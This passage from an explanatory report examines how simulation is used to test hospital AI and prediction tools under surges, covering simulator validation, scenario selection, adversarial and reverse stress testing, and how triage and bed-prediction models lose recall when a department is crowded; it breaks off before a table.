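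None of these checks is independent. The simulated patients and their treatment times came from the same test set that the simulation was compared with. The builders also calibrated the numbers of beds and clinicians on data from the same hospital. The close match mainly shows that the simulated queues add back about as much waiting as the builders removed. A comparison with a hospital or a year that supplied none of the inputs would be stronger evidence.

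Other models have had simpler checks. *Applying Multi-phase DES Approach for Modelling the Patient Journey* compares a simulated emergency department with the real one using a two-sample t test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. A model can pass this test and still produce far too few very long waits. Passing is also easier with less data, because larger differences can then be due to chance.

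### Simulating the illness as well as the queue

In the Boston emergency model, a patient who waits ten hours for a bed needs the same care as one who gets a bed immediately. This is a serious simplification, particularly in intensive care, where patients stay for days and their condition keeps changing. The usual solution is a Markov model, which puts each patient in one of a few states and moves them between states with fixed probabilities. For intensive care, the states might be no organ support, support for one organ system, support for two, discharged, and dead. Organ support here means help with breathing or maintaining blood pressure.

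*Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* describes a neural network that generates the course of each patient's illness instead. The researchers trained it on records from the same Boston hospital, covering 64 measurements and 25 types of event. Given a patient's history, the network predicts their condition at any later time. The program draws one possible outcome from that prediction, adds it to the history and repeats. The network supplies the patients, while a discrete-event simulator still handles the beds, staff and queues.

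The network's predictions of single outcomes range from very good to mediocre. In about 94 of 100 comparisons between a patient who will die in hospital and one who will survive, the patient who will die gets the higher risk score. For readmission within 30 days, the figure is 68 in 100. Simulated patients spent an average of 2.92 days in intensive care, close to the average of 2.80 for real patients.

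The network is much less accurate about organ support. Over 14 days, 44% of simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 30% of real ones. For circulatory support, the figures were 43% and 27%. The share of time patients spent on both at once was about half as large in the simulation as in reality. Breathing support that ended before the patient left the unit lasted an average of 21 hours in the simulation and 39 in reality. A tester would have to correct the network before relying on it to predict a ventilator shortage like the one at Sunrise.

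Simple Markov models were just as good at predicting how many patients would be in each state at each hour. The network's average error was 1.58%, compared with 1.53% for a Markov model and 1.24% for a version that also accounted for how long the patient had been in their current state. The network's advantage is that it uses the patient's history. Patients who have just gone from no support to support for one organ system are less likely to be off support within 24 hours than patients who have come down from support for two. The actual difference was 6.7 percentage points. The network predicted 6.4, while both Markov models predicted none.

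The paper's simulated surges used either 16 or 64 beds. Staffing ranged from one nurse, one senior doctor and one junior doctor to 12 nurses, four senior doctors and eight junior doctors. With the smallest team, going from 16 to 64 beds eliminated the wait for a bed but raised the average wait for a routine task from about 1.4 hours to between 3.6 and 4.6 hours. Adding nurses to the 16-bed unit shortened the queues for routine care but not the wait for a bed. Solving both problems required more beds and more staff together.

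The low-staffing scenario is more extreme than it looks. Each patient needs an hourly check that takes a nurse eight minutes on average, so one nurse with 16 patients has 128 minutes of checks to do every hour. The queue keeps growing, as it does with four clinicians and 10 arrivals. The average wait also counts only tasks that staff eventually started, so it leaves out checks that never happened.

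The simulated unit's queues can't be checked against real ones, because the hospital's data contain no staff rotas or records of how long tasks waited. The researchers took task durations from published ranges. They also ran the real courses of 128 patients through the simulated unit and compared the results with those from courses that the network had generated. With few staff, doing urgent tasks first reduced the total wait for urgent care by 15.0 hours per patient with the real courses and 15.8 hours with the generated ones. This is good evidence that the network can help compare rules for sharing out staff time. The network can't be used to estimate how many patients would die because care came late, since it was trained only on data from patients who received the usual care.

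### Why a match on ordinary days does not validate a surge

Two simulators can predict the same waits on an ordinary day but different waits in a surge. Suppose one has five clinicians who each always treat 2.5 patients an hour, as in the queue example, and the other has five who work 10% faster once arrivals reach 12 an hour. At 10 arrivals an hour, both give a mean wait of 13 minutes, so no amount of data from ordinary days could show which is right. At 12 an hour, the first gives 108 minutes and the second gives 24.

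Other responses have equally large effects. At 12 arrivals an hour, the wait is 10 minutes if the department calls in a sixth clinician and nobody speeds up. If the original five tire and slow down by 4%, the wait keeps growing.

The intensive-care models also produced different results when beds were scarce, although the network and the better of the two Markov models had both predicted the number of patients in each state to within 2%. In a simulated unit with 12 beds, the average wait for a bed was 44 hours with the network and 25 hours with the Markov model. Both showed that more beds would shorten the wait, so the direction of the effect was much more reliable than its size.

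Hospital staff change how they work when the hospital is crowded. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that staff in a crowded emergency department tend to favour patients who are likely to go home. But the Boston simulator gives beds to the most urgent patients however full the department is. On 7 October 2023, Soroka nearly doubled the number of doctors it had working on a Saturday and doubled its trauma places. Kadri, in *Minimizing Harm in Disasters*, lists other changes that come with lower standards of care in a disaster, including makeshift treatment areas, staff working outside their usual roles and unspoken decisions about who gets care first.

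Some disaster simulations leave these changes out. Fava, Giovannelli and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of different patient peak arrivals on an Emergency Department*, used detailed data on an Italian department's processes to simulate the sudden peak in arrivals that an earthquake might cause. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes a 13-day simulation in which an earthquake strikes after the second day. Its builders assumed that the department would behave the same way afterwards. They included the hospital's emergency plan, but the hospital had never used it, so they took the figures for it from interviews with medical staff.

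Cheng and colleagues simulated a six-week winter surge and the hospital's response to it. Arrivals of patients at the second and third levels of urgency peak at 37% above normal. Five days after the surge begins, the hospital goes from 337 beds to 400 by opening temporary areas and cancelling planned operations. This is a reasonable guess at what a hospital would do, but data from 2019 can't show whether the hospital could staff 63 more beds in midwinter. If it couldn't, patients would wait longer for a bed than in the simulation, and the software's early requests might achieve less.

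### The checks that remain

The best test of a simulator is whether it reproduces past surges, if the hospital has recorded any. Builders can calibrate it on ordinary weeks, then compare its predicted waits with those from the busiest winter weeks, which were left out of the calibration. Most hospitals have the records to do this, but success on winter weeks is weak evidence that the simulator would be accurate for an explosion. Delos Reyes and colleagues say that their results need checking against data from real mass-casualty incidents. For now, they point out that a large body of research on crowding also finds longer stays under heavier load. That research supports the direction of their results but can't confirm the size of the increase.

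Drills can partly fill the gap because they show how staff respond to a crowd of patients, which an ordinary day does not. Dewanti, Kanno and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating hospital disaster resilience using simulation*, calibrated a simulator with data from hospital disaster drills held between 2022 and 2024. They also measured how far patients' lengths of stay in the drills differed from those expected from staff surveys and written protocols. Staff in a drill know that no patient will die, so they may not work as fast as they would in a real emergency.

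Department staff can spot simulated rules that nobody follows in practice, such as a nurse never leaving a routine task for an emergency. Lygizou and Kalles describe a project in which NHS staff found the simulation more credible because they had helped to design it. Expert review is less reliable for checking numbers, because few clinicians have worked through a mass-casualty incident. Staff expectations can also differ from actual performance, and Dewanti and colleagues set out to measure that gap.

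Sensitivity analysis means changing one assumption at a time to see how much the result depends on it. The intensive-care researchers updated their simulated patients every 30, 60 or 120 minutes and found that the average delay before a task started changed by less than half a minute. Allowing late treatment to affect the later course of a patient's illness mattered far more, reducing the benefit of doing urgent tasks first from 13.4 hours per patient to 9.0.

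This kind of analysis can also find the point at which a department fails. *Simulation modelling of a patient surge in an emergency department* reports that nurses and space for the most urgent patients run short once those patients make up more than 20% of arrivals. It also found that the choice of statistical distribution for treatment times affected how well the model fitted one treatment room. The exponential distribution in the queue example is one such choice.

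Assumptions about staff are the ones most worth varying when testing an AI tool. A tester could run the same surge with clinicians working at normal speed, 10% faster and 10% slower, and again with two colleagues arriving after an hour. If the tool misses about the same number of patients each time, the choice of assumption matters little. If the number varies widely, the tester can report only the range until staff have been observed in a drill or a real surge.

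## How are test scenarios chosen?

A simulator tests a tool only under the conditions somebody enters. A full scenario specifies how many extra patients come, how fast and for how long, what injuries they have, and which staff are on duty at each hour. It also specifies the beds and equipment available, the quality of the data that reaches the tool, and how full the hospital is at the start. If the tester leaves one of these out, the simulator normally uses its value for an ordinary day.

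The speed of a surge can matter almost as much as its size. Staribacher and colleagues sent 75 casualties, five of them severely injured, to their simulated Vienna hospital over 90 minutes. The severely injured waited an average of 168 minutes for surgery. The wait rose to 191 minutes when the same patients arrived within 45 minutes, and fell to 138 when they arrived over 200 minutes. Adding 20% more casualties of every kind, which meant one more severely injured patient, lengthened the wait by about 20 minutes.

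Testers can easily forget to consider how full the hospital is when a scenario starts. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Hospital Surge Evaluation Tool* (2014), a manual for surprise drills, uses the hospital's actual patient count that day and warns that a drill in a nearly empty emergency department may not stretch the staff. A simulation that starts with empty beds has the same weakness, so testers should run several ordinary days before the incident begins.

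### Why a weekend is not a percentage cut

Delos Reyes and colleagues simulated short staffing by removing 5, 10, 15 or 20% of clinicians throughout a four-day incident. With 20% fewer clinicians, the median stay rose from 5.8 to 8.7 hours. This is a reasonable test of general understaffing, but at weekends hospitals cut some kinds of staff and barely reduce others.

The Vienna hospital's night team shows how a percentage cut differs from a specific absence. The team has 52 people, including 20 general nurses and two radiology assistants. A 20% cut across all roles would remove four of those nurses and 0.4 of a radiology assistant. If one radiology assistant is off sick, the team is only 2% smaller but has lost half its imaging staff.

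Staribacher and colleagues simulated 2,187 combinations of staff to see which roles mattered most. Each extra radiology assistant cut the time severely injured patients spent in the emergency department by about 35 minutes on average. An extra junior doctor on rotation cut it by about 10 minutes, and an extra general nurse made no clear difference. Most of the benefit probably came in the smallest teams, since adding a radiology assistant and a surgical assistant to the normal night team shortened the wait for surgery by less than six minutes.

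A weekend scenario also needs slower services. In the Boston simulator, adding 20 minutes to laboratory tests raised the median stay to 8.4 hours, nearly as much as losing a fifth of the clinicians. The simulated patients should be sicker too, as people admitted at weekends tend to be.

Delos Reyes and colleagues changed only one of these conditions at a time. They expect combined changes to lengthen stays further and lead to similar findings. That is very likely right about the direction, but the size of a combined effect is hard to guess from separate tests. The single queue with five clinicians and 10 arrivals an hour, which has a mean wait of 13 minutes, shows why:

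| Change | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| 10% more arrivals | 29 minutes |
| Clinicians work 10% slower | 35 minutes |
| Both | 227 minutes |

Adding the two separate increases to the original wait would give a predicted wait of 51 minutes. These waits are long-run averages, so one bad night would be less extreme, but a tool that handles each change separately could still fail when both happen at once.

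### Replaying, writing and sampling

The simplest way to choose a scenario is to replay a real event. The details fit together because they happened, and testers can compare the simulation with what the hospital went through. But a replay covers only the way that event unfolded, and the records may be incomplete or contradictory, like Barzilai's casualty counts. Preparing only for past events also leaves a hospital unprotected against new kinds of events.

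Experts can write scenarios for events that have never happened. The American drill manual includes a default bombing scenario with 250 patients, based on published reports of real attacks. About 8% arrive in the first batch, then 22%, 34% and 36% at 15-minute intervals. Nobody in the first batch is critically injured, but 23% of the last batch are. Overall, 14% of patients are critically injured, 18% moderately and 68% lightly. The program draws each patient at random from a pool of written descriptions, so staff can repeat the drill with different patients.

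Written scenarios are limited by what their writers can imagine and what they think others will accept. The manual recommends a number of patients that will stress the hospital "without appearing ridiculous to players". That makes sense for a drill, which fails if staff don't take it seriously, but a simulator has no players to convince. Experts also make ordinary mistakes. The manual suggests about half as many patients as the hospital has beds, but its example is 150 patients for a 100-bed hospital, three times as many as the rule gives.

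A third method is to fit statistical distributions to the hospital's records and draw thousands of scenarios from them. If the distributions are accurate, the results also show how often a problem is likely to occur. But random draws often miss rare conditions. If a tool fails under a combination that occurs on one day in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 days has about a 90% chance of missing it. Testers can deliberately draw severe values more often and give them less weight in the results (importance sampling). The results still depend on the fitted distributions, which are based mostly on data from ordinary days.

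In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko suggest that banks compromise by spreading a modest number of scenarios evenly over the range of possible conditions. For a hospital, this would include intermediate surges as well as the largest. That is useful because the biggest surge isn't always the hardest test, as TariVerdi and colleagues found for surgery waits.

### Scenarios written by a language model

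Experts need time to write scenarios. Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty Incident Simulation Scenarios?*, used GPT-4 instead. They gave it American injury and accident statistics, and it wrote ten scenarios, including a road crash, a building fire and a mass shooting, with 62 patients in total. Each scenario took less than a minute to generate and cost about four cents.

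Two raters with trauma training scored the scenarios out of 100. The median was 78.5, compared with 94 for two published scenarios written by people. The raters then suggested corrections, which took a median of 25 minutes per scenario. In the shooting scenario, for example, the revised version added a plan for massive blood transfusion and sent some unstable patients straight to surgery. After the corrections, the median score rose to 94.

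This is weak evidence that the corrected scenarios are as good as human ones. The raters appear to have scored revisions they had requested themselves, and there were only two human scenarios for comparison. The paper also gives two different figures, 1.00 and 0.667, for the raters' agreement on those two scenarios.

The scoring system ignores triage accuracy, use of resources and surge capacity, as Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation matters more for testing hospital tools, because a scenario could score 94 without straining a hospital. The scenarios have about six patients each, fewer than a typical European mass shooting. They were written to train staff, and that is still their best use. A language model could help write the patient descriptions for a simulator, while the tester takes arrival times and staffing from real data.

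Using a language model to write the scenarios carries an extra risk if the tool being tested is also a language model. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on controlling AI systems in hospitals and other operations, warns that a second model often shares the first one's training data and blind spots. The scenarios may therefore leave out the unusual patients that the tool handles badly.

### Searching for conditions in which the tool fails

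A scenario can be severe without testing the right weakness. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, showed this with foreign-currency loans worth a total of one million euros. The expected profit was about 16,000 euros, and a hand-picked recession in which the economy shrank by 3% reduced it by only about 50 euros. A computer search for the worst equally plausible scenario found one with an expected loss of about 98,000 euros. The loans were exposed to the exchange rate, which barely changed in the recession scenario.

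Engineers use a similar search to test aircraft and cars. In adaptive stress testing, a program controls everything in the simulation except the system being tested and looks for the most likely way to make that system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the program chose how the pedestrian moved and how much error to add to the car's sensors. It lost points for unlikely choices. If a run ended without a collision, the program lost another 10,000 points plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. Runs that ended with the car closer to the pedestrian therefore lost fewer points, and the program gradually learned which choices led to a crash.

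For a hospital, the program could vary each hour's arrivals, injuries and staff absences to find the most likely sequence of events in a night that ends with a triage tool leaving a bleeding patient in the waiting room. *Assured autonomy* proposes a related search over arrivals, severity and treatment times. The hospital would then choose staffing, beds and triage thresholds that remain safe in the worst case.

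The basic method often finds failures that nobody could have prevented. In the car test, most collisions were not the car's fault, and in one the pedestrian walked into its side. The hospital equivalent would be 500 casualties arriving at once with two doctors on duty, when patients would die whatever the tool recommended. Corso and colleagues therefore counted only collisions in which the car had broken safe-driving rules. The method also tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, so they gave the program extra points for collisions unlike those it had already found.

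In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) ran a new aircraft collision-avoidance system in parallel with the one it was due to replace, and searched for situations in which only the new one failed. A hospital could similarly compare its simulated performance with and without the AI tool, which would reveal harm caused by the tool and exclude disasters that no tool could have prevented.

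Scenario discovery summarises a long list of failures as simple ranges that are easier to act on, such as "more than 12 arrivals an hour and fewer than two senior doctors". This can take many simulation runs, especially if the simulator has many settings. *REDS* (2019) describes a way to cut the number of runs by 50 to 75% on average, by training a fast prediction model on a few simulations and using it to label further cases.

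A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, as Lee and colleagues point out. A search can also find failures that exist only in the simulator. If simulated doctors never speed up in a crisis, for instance, the program may pick surges that real doctors would handle. Staff should therefore check the scenarios it finds before anyone changes the tool.

### Working back from an unacceptable outcome

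In reverse stress testing, an organisation picks an outcome it could not accept, such as insolvency for a bank, and looks for what could cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) quotes the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, recommending the method alongside ordinary stress tests. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) describes how to look for the combination of shocks that best fits both the bad outcome and how those shocks have moved together in the past.

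In a reverse stress test, a hospital might start from a failure, such as severely injured patients waiting more than two hours for surgery on average, and work out what would cause it. The Vienna simulations come close to doing this, although Staribacher and colleagues did not present them as a reverse stress test. With the smallest night team and all casualties arriving within 90 minutes, the hospital could treat about three severely injured patients within that limit, fewer than the five it is expected to take under its disaster plan.

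With reverse stress testing, nobody has to guess the event first. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) argues that ordinary stress tests reveal only weaknesses that fit the scenarios chosen in advance. *Stress-testing the Resilience of the Austrian Healthcare System Using Agent-Based Simulation* (2022) reports that even ordinary stress tests are less common in healthcare than in finance, so the reverse method is probably underused there. In that study, researchers simulated removing doctors from a specialty one by one to see whether their patients could find another doctor.

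The method finds only conditions that lead to the outcomes on the list. A hospital that starts from delayed surgery won't find the conditions in which its tool sends home an elderly patient with pneumonia. Many combinations of conditions can also lead to the same outcome, and testers may have only past data to judge which is most likely. An automated search can find these combinations, so in practice the two methods overlap.

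### How severe is still plausible?

A hospital learns little from a very mild scenario, and managers may dismiss one that seems absurd. Breuer and colleagues suggest setting a limit on how implausible a scenario can be, then searching for the worst case within that limit. They measure implausibility with the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a combination of conditions lies from the average, allowing for how much each condition usually varies and whether the conditions tend to rise together.

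For two conditions, such as daily arrivals and staff absence, the distance is

d = √[(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)]

where x and y are the numbers of standard deviations above average, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose both are two standard deviations above average. If they are independent, r is 0 and the distance is √8, or 2.83. If the correlation is 0.5, the distance is √(4 / 0.75), or 2.31. The combination is more plausible if the two tend to rise together, as they do in winter.

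| Arrivals | Staff absence | Distance if independent | Distance if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| +2 | +1 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| +2 | Average | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| +2 | −2 | 2.83 | 4.00 |

When the correlation between arrivals and staff absence is taken into account, a surge with average absence is exactly as implausible as a surge with very high absence. A tester who raises arrivals but leaves absence at its average therefore gets an easier test that is no more realistic. Breuer and colleagues recommend setting the remaining conditions to their expected values given the ones the tester has changed. Here that means setting absence one standard deviation above average, which gives the smallest possible distance for a surge of this size.

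The hospital has to choose the limit by deciding how much risk it will accept, because the formula doesn't determine it. A higher limit allows scenarios that are more severe and further from normal conditions.

The distance works best for conditions that vary from day to day, such as winter demand and sickness. It can be badly wrong for a mass-casualty incident if the averages and correlations come from ordinary days. If a department averages 130 arrivals a day, with a standard deviation of 15, an incident that adds 75 casualties puts that day five standard deviations above average. Under a normal distribution, such a day would occur about once in 9,500 years. Real incidents are far more common because their causes differ from those of ordinary daily variation. The distance is also the same whether the 75 extra patients are flu cases spread over a day or casualties arriving within 90 minutes.

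Correlations can reverse in an emergency. On ordinary winter days, high demand may coincide with fewer staff, but at Soroka extra doctors came in along with the casualties. Other conditions hardly vary in ordinary records. If nearly every patient in those records has a known name, a night when half the patients are unidentified, as happened at Sunrise, will look practically impossible.

The tester should therefore judge the incident and its background separately. The tester can check whether the incident is plausible by using records of incidents elsewhere and physical limits, such as the number of seats on a coach. The Mahalanobis distance is still useful for the background if the tester calculates it from comparable days, such as winter Saturdays.

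### A complete scenario: a coach crash in January

The example below describes a test of a decision-support tool that ranks waiting patients by urgency and leaves the final choice to a nurse. The hospital and its figures are invented.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Incident | Coach crash at 22:00 on a Saturday in January, with 45 casualties |
| Arrivals | 10 casualties between 22:30 and 23:00, 20 in the next half-hour and 15 in the last, at random times within each |
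| Injuries | 3 severe (all after 23:00), 12 moderate and 30 slight, copied from records of past road crashes |
| Other patients | 8 an hour at 22:00, falling to 3 an hour by 04:00, including many older people with chest infections |
| Starting occupancy | 97% of 450 beds full, 2 intensive-care beds free and 8 patients in the emergency department waiting for a ward |
| Emergency doctors | 1 senior and 4 junior until midnight, then 3 junior; the senior stays on for the incident |
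| Other staff | 9 emergency nurses (1 more is off sick), 1 radiographer and 1 surgical team |
| Off-duty staff | Nobody arrives in the first hour; half of those called arrive in the second |
| Equipment and supplies | 2 operating rooms, 1 CT scanner, 4 free ventilators and 20 units of type O-negative blood, with more after two hours |
| Services | Laboratory results take 20 minutes longer than on a weekday |
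| Data | A third of casualties have no name or medical history until 02:00; vital signs reach the tool 15 minutes late |
| Length | Three ordinary days before the crash, then until 22:00 on Sunday |
| Measured | Time to surgery, the rank of each severely injured patient and waits for urgent patients who were not in the crash |
| Comparison | The same nights with nurses ranking patients without the tool |

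The tester should define failure before the first run. In this example, the tool fails if any of these happens:

- Severely injured patients wait more than two hours for surgery in at least two more runs per 100 than without the tool.
- In more than one run per 100, the tool ranks a severely injured patient below a slightly injured one for over 10 minutes.
- Urgent patients who were not in the crash wait at least 15 minutes longer on average than without the tool.

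The number of casualties was chosen to be close to what such a hospital could manage. It is 60% of the number in the Vienna hospital's plan, with the same mix of injuries. At the full number, the simulated Vienna hospital, without an AI tool, got severely injured patients to surgery within two hours in only 4.8% of cases. A test that severe would reveal little about the tool, because most patients would miss the two-hour limit anyway.

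Each pair of runs, one with the tool and one without, should have the same patients arriving at the same times. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, a severely injured patient misses the two-hour limit in 200 runs without the tool and 210 with it. The tool passes on that measure, because the difference is one run per 100. But the same totals could result if the tool prevented a delay in 50 pairs and caused one in 60. Those 60 are the most useful to examine, since the delays may have a common cause, such as missing medical histories.

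This comparison is fair only if the simulated nurses make mistakes at a realistic rate. If they never make mistakes, the tool can't improve on their ranking, and if they make too many, even a poor tool will look helpful. A drill at the hospital would be a better source for these rates than the simulator's builders.

The tester can then change one part of the scenario at a time to find out what caused a failure. Running the same crash on a Wednesday afternoon shows how much the weekend night contributed, and running the Saturday without a crash shows whether the tool was already performing poorly. The tester also needs to try a wide range of numbers for the off-duty staff who come in. Staribacher and colleagues cite studies in which between 18% and 84% of the hospital employees reached would turn up.

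## How do prediction models hold up, in simulation and in real emergencies?

When an emergency department is filling up, a bed planner most needs to know which patients will still be there in four hours. Delos Reyes and colleagues used their simulated Boston department to test whether three models could still predict this in a surge. One was the random forest, which found 92% of the long stays in the real test set. Another used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects errors from earlier trees. The third was a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. All three had trained on the same ordinary records and made their predictions at triage from the patient's details alone.

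### Three models in a simulated surge

Each simulated incident lasted four days. Each version changed one condition by raising daily arrivals by 5 to 20%, removing 5 to 20% of clinicians, or adding 5 to 20 minutes to laboratory tests. The researchers ran every version 1,000 times and scored the models only on patients who arrived during the four days. In the table, precision and recall are for the random forest. The last three columns show how many long-staying patients each model missed per 100 patients.

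| Condition | Stayed over 4 hours | Precision | Recall | Missed: random forest | Missed: gradient boosting | Missed: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 80% | 91% | 6.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| 5% more arrivals | 78% | 82% | 90% | 7.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| 10% more arrivals | 81% | 84% | 89% | 9.2 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 15% more arrivals | 85% | 87% | 88% | 10.4 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 20% more arrivals | 87% | 88% | 87% | 11.2 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
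| 5% fewer clinicians | 76% | 81% | 91% | 7.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 10% fewer clinicians | 78% | 83% | 90% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 15% fewer clinicians | 84% | 87% | 89% | 9.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 20% fewer clinicians | 88% | 90% | 88% | 10.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Tests 5 minutes slower | 79% | 84% | 90% | 7.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Tests 10 minutes slower | 83% | 87% | 90% | 8.6 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| Tests 15 minutes slower | 86% | 89% | 89% | 9.6 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
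| Tests 20 minutes slower | 89% | 92% | 88% | 10.7 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

Delos Reyes and colleagues report that recall fell by one to four percentage points and that the models missed one to five more long-staying patients per 100. Precision rose by 1 to 12 points. Even a four-point fall in recall can mean many more missed patients, because the surge also brings more arrivals. At Boston's usual 130 arrivals a day, the random forest misses about 9 long-staying patients daily. With 20% more arrivals, it misses about 18.

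Gradient boosting missed the fewest patients in every version, mainly because it flags about 90 patients in 100, while the random forest flags 86. The order of the three models never changed, so a hospital would choose the same one with or without the surge test. The test is more useful for deciding how far to trust the chosen model, because with 20% more arrivals, gradient boosting missed more patients than the random forest did on normal days.

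Results also varied by chance from run to run. In roughly 95% of runs, the random forest missed 4 to 9 patients per 100 with normal arrivals, 5 to 11 with 5% more arrivals, and 8 to 14 with 20% more. Because the first two ranges overlap, a real department that had a single four-day surge of 5% could not tell from its own figures whether the model had got worse.

### Why precision rises while recall falls

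The random forest flags about the same number of patients in every version, because the patients are of the same kind and the model has no information about the queue. Overload changes only what happens to patients afterwards. The counts below are per 100 patients, calculated from the published rates.

| | Normal | 20% more arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, stayed over 4 hours | 68 | 76 |
| Flagged, left within 4 hours | 17 | 10 |
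| Not flagged, stayed over 4 hours | 7 | 11 |
| Not flagged, left within 4 hours | 8 | 3 |

With the extra arrivals, 12 more patients in every 100 stay over four hours. The model had flagged seven or eight of them, so predictions that would have been false alarms are now correct, and precision rises. The other four or five become misses. The model catches about 62% of the new long stays, compared with 91% of the usual ones, and overall recall falls to 87%.

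The number of misses depends on how many patients stay long and on recall:

missed patients per 100 = long stays per 100 × (1 − recall)

On normal days, the random forest misses 8.9% of long stays. At that rate, it would have missed 7.7 long stays per 100 patients in the surge, 1.1 more than usual, but it actually missed 4.6 more than usual. About 1 of those extra misses came from the larger number of long stays, and about 3.5 came from lower recall.

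*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* separates data drift, in which the patients change, from concept drift, in which similar patients have different outcomes, for example because the hospital has changed how it works. Either can cause such errors. The Boston surge is almost entirely concept drift, so more records of the same kind would not fix it. Delos Reyes and colleagues suggest giving models information about the department, such as how full it is, but they did not test whether this restores recall.

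The type of overload matters as well as the amount. Slowing laboratory tests by 20 minutes produced more long stays than increasing arrivals by 20%, yet the random forest missed slightly fewer patients. It probably tends to flag patients who need blood tests anyway.

Recall and precision also make the model look better than it is on a very bad day. If every patient stayed over four hours, the random forest would still flag 86 in 100, giving it 86% recall and 100% precision. With this mix of patients, recall could hardly fall further, even though the prediction would be worthless. The change is easier to see among the patients the model does not flag. Normally a little over half of them leave within four hours, but with 20% more arrivals only about one in five does, so a planner who had learned to count on those beds would usually be wrong.

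A hospital using the model in a surge would therefore do better to predict an outcome that still varies between patients, such as who will stay more than 12 hours.

### How mild the simulated surge was

The scenarios that Delos Reyes and colleagues describe as mass-casualty incidents are closer in demand to a busy week in winter. A 20% rise in Boston adds 26 patients a day, or about one an hour. In comparison, arrivals at Soroka peaked at 83 an hour, and Sunrise received roughly 140 an hour.

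The simulated incidents also include no new kinds of injury. This could affect predictions in ways that are hard to guess, since sicker patients do not always stay longer. In the real Boston test set, patients going to intensive care spent a median of 5.2 hours in the department, compared with 7.1 hours for those going to a ward. Many shooting victims leave for surgery within minutes, while half of Soroka's casualties went home from the emergency department. A model trained on ordinary patients might wrongly predict long stays for both groups, which would lower its precision.

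The experiment tested changes only one at a time and looked only at length of stay, and no data from a real incident have yet confirmed its results. The finding that crowding lowers recall for this kind of model is convincing because the reason is simple and all three models showed the effect. The four-point figure applies only to a mild surge of ordinary patients.

### Starting emergency measures early

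In the Boston experiment nobody acts on the predictions. Two other simulations from 2026 use a prediction to trigger a response.

Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*, simulated a large American emergency department with 75 treatment rooms. Its full-capacity protocol, a set of measures for crowded days, adds ten hallway beds and five temporary nurses and stops transfers from other hospitals, which make up about 3% of visits. Hospitals usually start such protocols after crowding has set in, and the measures then take about three hours to arrange, so the researchers tested whether starting earlier would help.

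The simulated department counts as crowded when the number of people waiting passes a threshold:

threshold = μ + zσ

Here μ is the average number waiting over the previous 48 hours, σ is the standard deviation, and z sets how cautious the rule is. With an average of 10 people waiting, a standard deviation of 4 and z set at 2, the threshold is 18. The usual strategy starts the protocol when the actual number reaches the threshold. The early strategy uses a model that forecasts the number waiting six hours ahead, with an average error of about 2.5 patients. It starts the protocol if the forecast exceeds the threshold for two hours in a row.

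The early strategy also starts the protocol without a forecast if the queue has grown for four hours and more than 80% of treatment rooms are in use. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit comes from this rule, so a hospital might get part of the improvement without machine learning.

Aram and colleagues ran ten one-year simulations of each strategy. With z at 2, starting early reduced the time above the crowding threshold by about 5%, and each activation of the protocol was about two hours shorter. With z at 1, which triggers the protocol more readily, the time above the threshold fell by about 21%. These differences were statistically significant. The average stay fell by only about four minutes and the average wait by about one minute, and neither change was significant.

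The burden on staff is harder to judge. According to the paper, the early strategy triggered the protocol "around 10 times more", which could mean ten extra activations a year or ten times as many. Ten extra is more likely, because the increase is later described as "slightly more often". The simulation also assumes that everyone follows the protocol fully once it begins. When the measures took five hours to arrange, starting early helped less unless the hospital also supplied more beds and nurses.

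None of these results comes from a surge. Aram and colleagues left out data from the Covid-19 period. Their published arrival rates, which total about 184 patients a day, vary by time of day but not by day of the week or season. Nurse staffing follows the same daily pattern all year. The simulated department therefore becomes crowded only by chance. The forecasting model was also trained on queues the simulator produced, which makes its task easier than in a real hospital.

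The moving threshold could cause trouble in a long surge. For example, if 25 people are waiting on average after two days of winter demand and the standard deviation is still 4, the threshold rises from 18 to 33. Under both strategies, a queue that would have set off the protocol two days earlier would then count as normal. A fixed upper limit on the threshold would prevent this, which would be easy to check in a simulated winter. The team plans a controlled pilot in the real department, which will test whether staff trust the forecasts and can act on them.

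### Asking for ward beds early

Cheng and colleagues tested their bed-request software in a simulated winter as well as in ordinary conditions. The department currently requests a ward bed only after a doctor has decided to admit the patient, who then waits about four hours for it. Each hour, the software estimates how many of the patients in the department will need admission and requests beds in advance. The beds are not for named patients, so errors about individuals partly cancel out.

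The simplest rule adds up the admission probabilities of the patients present. The simulation sorts patients at triage into two groups, one with an 8.5% chance of admission and the other with a 57.7% chance. With 20 patients from each group, the expected number of admissions is 1.7 + 11.5, or about 13, so the software requests 13 beds, minus any it has already requested. The newsvendor rule is more flexible and balances the harm of a patient waiting for a bed against the waste of a bed standing empty. It is named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell. The researchers also tried a rule derived from a mathematical decision model and one learned by trial and error in the simpler simulator.

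The table gives averages in minutes. The newsvendor rule has several settings, and the one shown is a middling choice.

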